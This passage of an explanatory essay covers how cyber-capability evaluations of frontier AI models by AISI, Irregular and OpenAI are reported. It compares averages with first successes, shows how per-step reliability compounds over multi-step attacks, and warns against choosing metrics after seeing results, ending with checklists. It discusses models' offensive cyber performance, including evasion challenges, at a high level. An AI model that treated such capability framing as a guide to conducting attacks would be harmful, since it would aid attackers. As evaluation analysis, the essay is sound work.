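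The same results would have sounded quite different if the rules had been swapped. Under the rule for expert tasks, models had already reached the apprentice milestone in 2023, when they were completing some apprentice tasks. Under the rule for apprentice tasks, the expert finding would have been a percentage, probably a low one. A writer who wanted to reassure people could also have reported that the best models still failed half the time at tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience.

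AISI's choice is defensible. An average suits a tier on which models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and a first success is worth reporting on a tier where every earlier model scored zero. But readers who see the two findings together may assume that models had become fairly capable at expert work as well as half-reliable at apprentice work. The results support only the claim about apprentice work.

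The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the expert task as "requiring up to 10 years of experience", where AISI had written "over 10 years". The change turned a minimum into a maximum and made the achievement sound smaller.

The press release also reports that the length of some cyber tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every eight months. It omits that AISI had called eight months an upper bound, so readers couldn't tell that AISI thought progress might be faster. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, which suggests that the qualification mattered.

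The press release also omitted some reassuring evidence. AISI had tested models on the first three of nine stages in a simulated network attack. The models were improving at the easiest stage, but success rates on the other two remained low. The government did warn that the results came from controlled tests and weren't an assessment of real-world risk.

The 50% might also have been higher if the model had been given better instructions and tools. On a separate set of cyber tasks, AISI raised one model's score by nearly ten percentage points by refining both. The improved setup reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as many tokens as a basic one.

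In hindsight, neither finding was too alarming. By spring 2026, the leading models were averaging about 70% on AISI's expert tier.

### Matching the figure to the question

Much of the apparent disagreement in these examples comes from using one figure to answer several questions. It is better to start by deciding what the reader needs to know.

| Question | Figure to lead with | What to put beside it |
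|---|---|---|
| Could the model help a novice? | Average success rate on tiers beyond a novice's ability | Results from tests with real novices |
| What could a skilled attacker gain? | Successes on the hardest tiers, as counts | Near misses and the budget allowed |
| Would attacks work reliably at scale? | Average success rate, or share of challenges solved every time | Cost per success |
| How fast is ability growing? | Change on the same challenges under the same conditions | Results for several older models |

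The easiest tier is often a poor guide to how much a model helps novices, who gain most when it can do something they couldn't do themselves. That may include hard challenges if the model needs no guidance. Irregular estimates that GPT-5.2's successful run on Spell Bound cost less than $20, and thinks someone with low-to-moderate security knowledge might now be able to exploit flaws that were previously beyond them. The average success rate matters for novices because they can't easily repair a failed attempt.

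Capture-the-flag scores don't measure this help directly, because the model works alone. A novice might choose a poor target or fail to recognise a wrong answer. Tests like RAND's, in which people attempted challenges with a chatbot, are better evidence, though they cost more and take longer.

A skilled attacker can use unfinished work that a novice would have to abandon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0 on Spell Bound, but a cryptographer who could install the software would have found its half-finished solution valuable. The hard-tier count therefore understates how much the model can help experts. Reporting partial results corrects some of this understatement. In FrontierCyber, for example, Irregular installs an app with a distinctive name on a test phone. If a model attacking the phone through its browser mentions that name, it has probably reached information that the browser should have kept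 from it, even if it never finds the flag.

Reports need another figure to show reliability. OpenAI lists consistency as one of three skills behind severe cyberattacks, since an attacker who rarely fails can strike many targets and is harder to notice. It declined to rate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "High" partly because the model still made too many mistakes on CVE-Bench. Small differences in reliability also add up over a long attack. A model that succeeds at each of five independent steps 40% of the time completes all five about 1% of the time, compared with 59% for a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time.

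Counting challenges solved at least once can even make this kind of progress look like a decline. Irregular reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 of its medium and hard single-task challenges at least once. GPT-6 Astra later solved only 20. But Astra succeeded on every attempt at the network attack and vulnerability challenges, which neither earlier model had done in both categories, so the two challenges it never solved must both have been on evasion. The perfect scores matter more to someone worried about attacks at scale, while the evasion results are more relevant to stealthy attacks.

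The trend matters most to people whose decisions take effect months later, such as officials drafting rules or companies planning their defences. A single model's score is of little use to them. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of "High" but predicted that its models would reach that level in the near future. A newspaper that reported only the rating would have left out the prediction, which was more useful to these readers. By March 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.4 as "High", as it had already done with GPT-5.3-Codex.

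### Choosing before or after seeing the results

Leading with a single figure is justified if it answers the reader's question and the writer would have used it whatever the result. A writer who looks at all the results first can nearly always find a figure that supports a preferred story. Suppose two equally good models are tested on a suite with three tiers. If there are no ties and luck on each tier is independent, the newer model has a seven in eight chance of leading on at least one tier. Its developer can then announce an improvement on that tier without stating anything false.

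Readers can check whether a writer applies the same rule when the results change, even though they can't see the writer's intentions. Irregular was consistent at first. In both August and November 2025, it cited failures on hard challenges as a reason to expect only limited help for attackers. By that reasoning, five successes out of five on hard challenges in March 2026 should have supported a stronger conclusion. The GPT-5.4 card reports that count without drawing a conclusion from it, and interprets only the results on multi-stage scenarios, where GPT-5.4 had solved 5 of 11.

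There may be a good reason for this. The hard tier was saturated by then, and scenarios are more like real attacks. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.4 as "High", so it wasn't playing down the risk. But OpenAI should have told readers who had relied on the hard tier in November that its results now supported the opposite conclusion.

The "Critical" rating is a better example of a rule fixed in advance. OpenAI used the same definition for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 as for GPT-6 Astra in September. It did replace the test it had used to rule out "Critical" for Sol with other benchmarks and the expert-led attacks. Changing the test just before a new result is less suspicious here than it would normally be, because the rating obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and a company choosing a convenient test would more likely have chosen one that its model failed.

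Evaluators sometimes have to change the headline figure after seeing the results, such as when a challenge turns out to be broken or every model gets the maximum score. The change is fair if they explain it and apply the new rule to earlier models too.

### A checklist

For writers:

1. Write down the question and the lead figure before testing starts.
2. Put the tier, the number of challenges, the number of attempts and the budget in the same sentence as the figure, or the one after it.
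3. Publish every tier's count, including the ones that weaken the story.
4. If one finding is an average and another is a first success, make the difference plain.
5. Test at least one earlier model under the same conditions.
6. If the lead figure has changed since the last report, give the old one too.

For readers:

1. Find out whether "solved" means every time, usually or once.
2. Look for the hardest tier and count its challenges before trusting a zero.
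3. Check whether the model had enough turns, tokens and tools to show what it could do.
4. Work out one other figure from the same results, such as the tier-weighted average, and see whether the story survives.
5. Check the date, and look for a newer model's result on the same tier.
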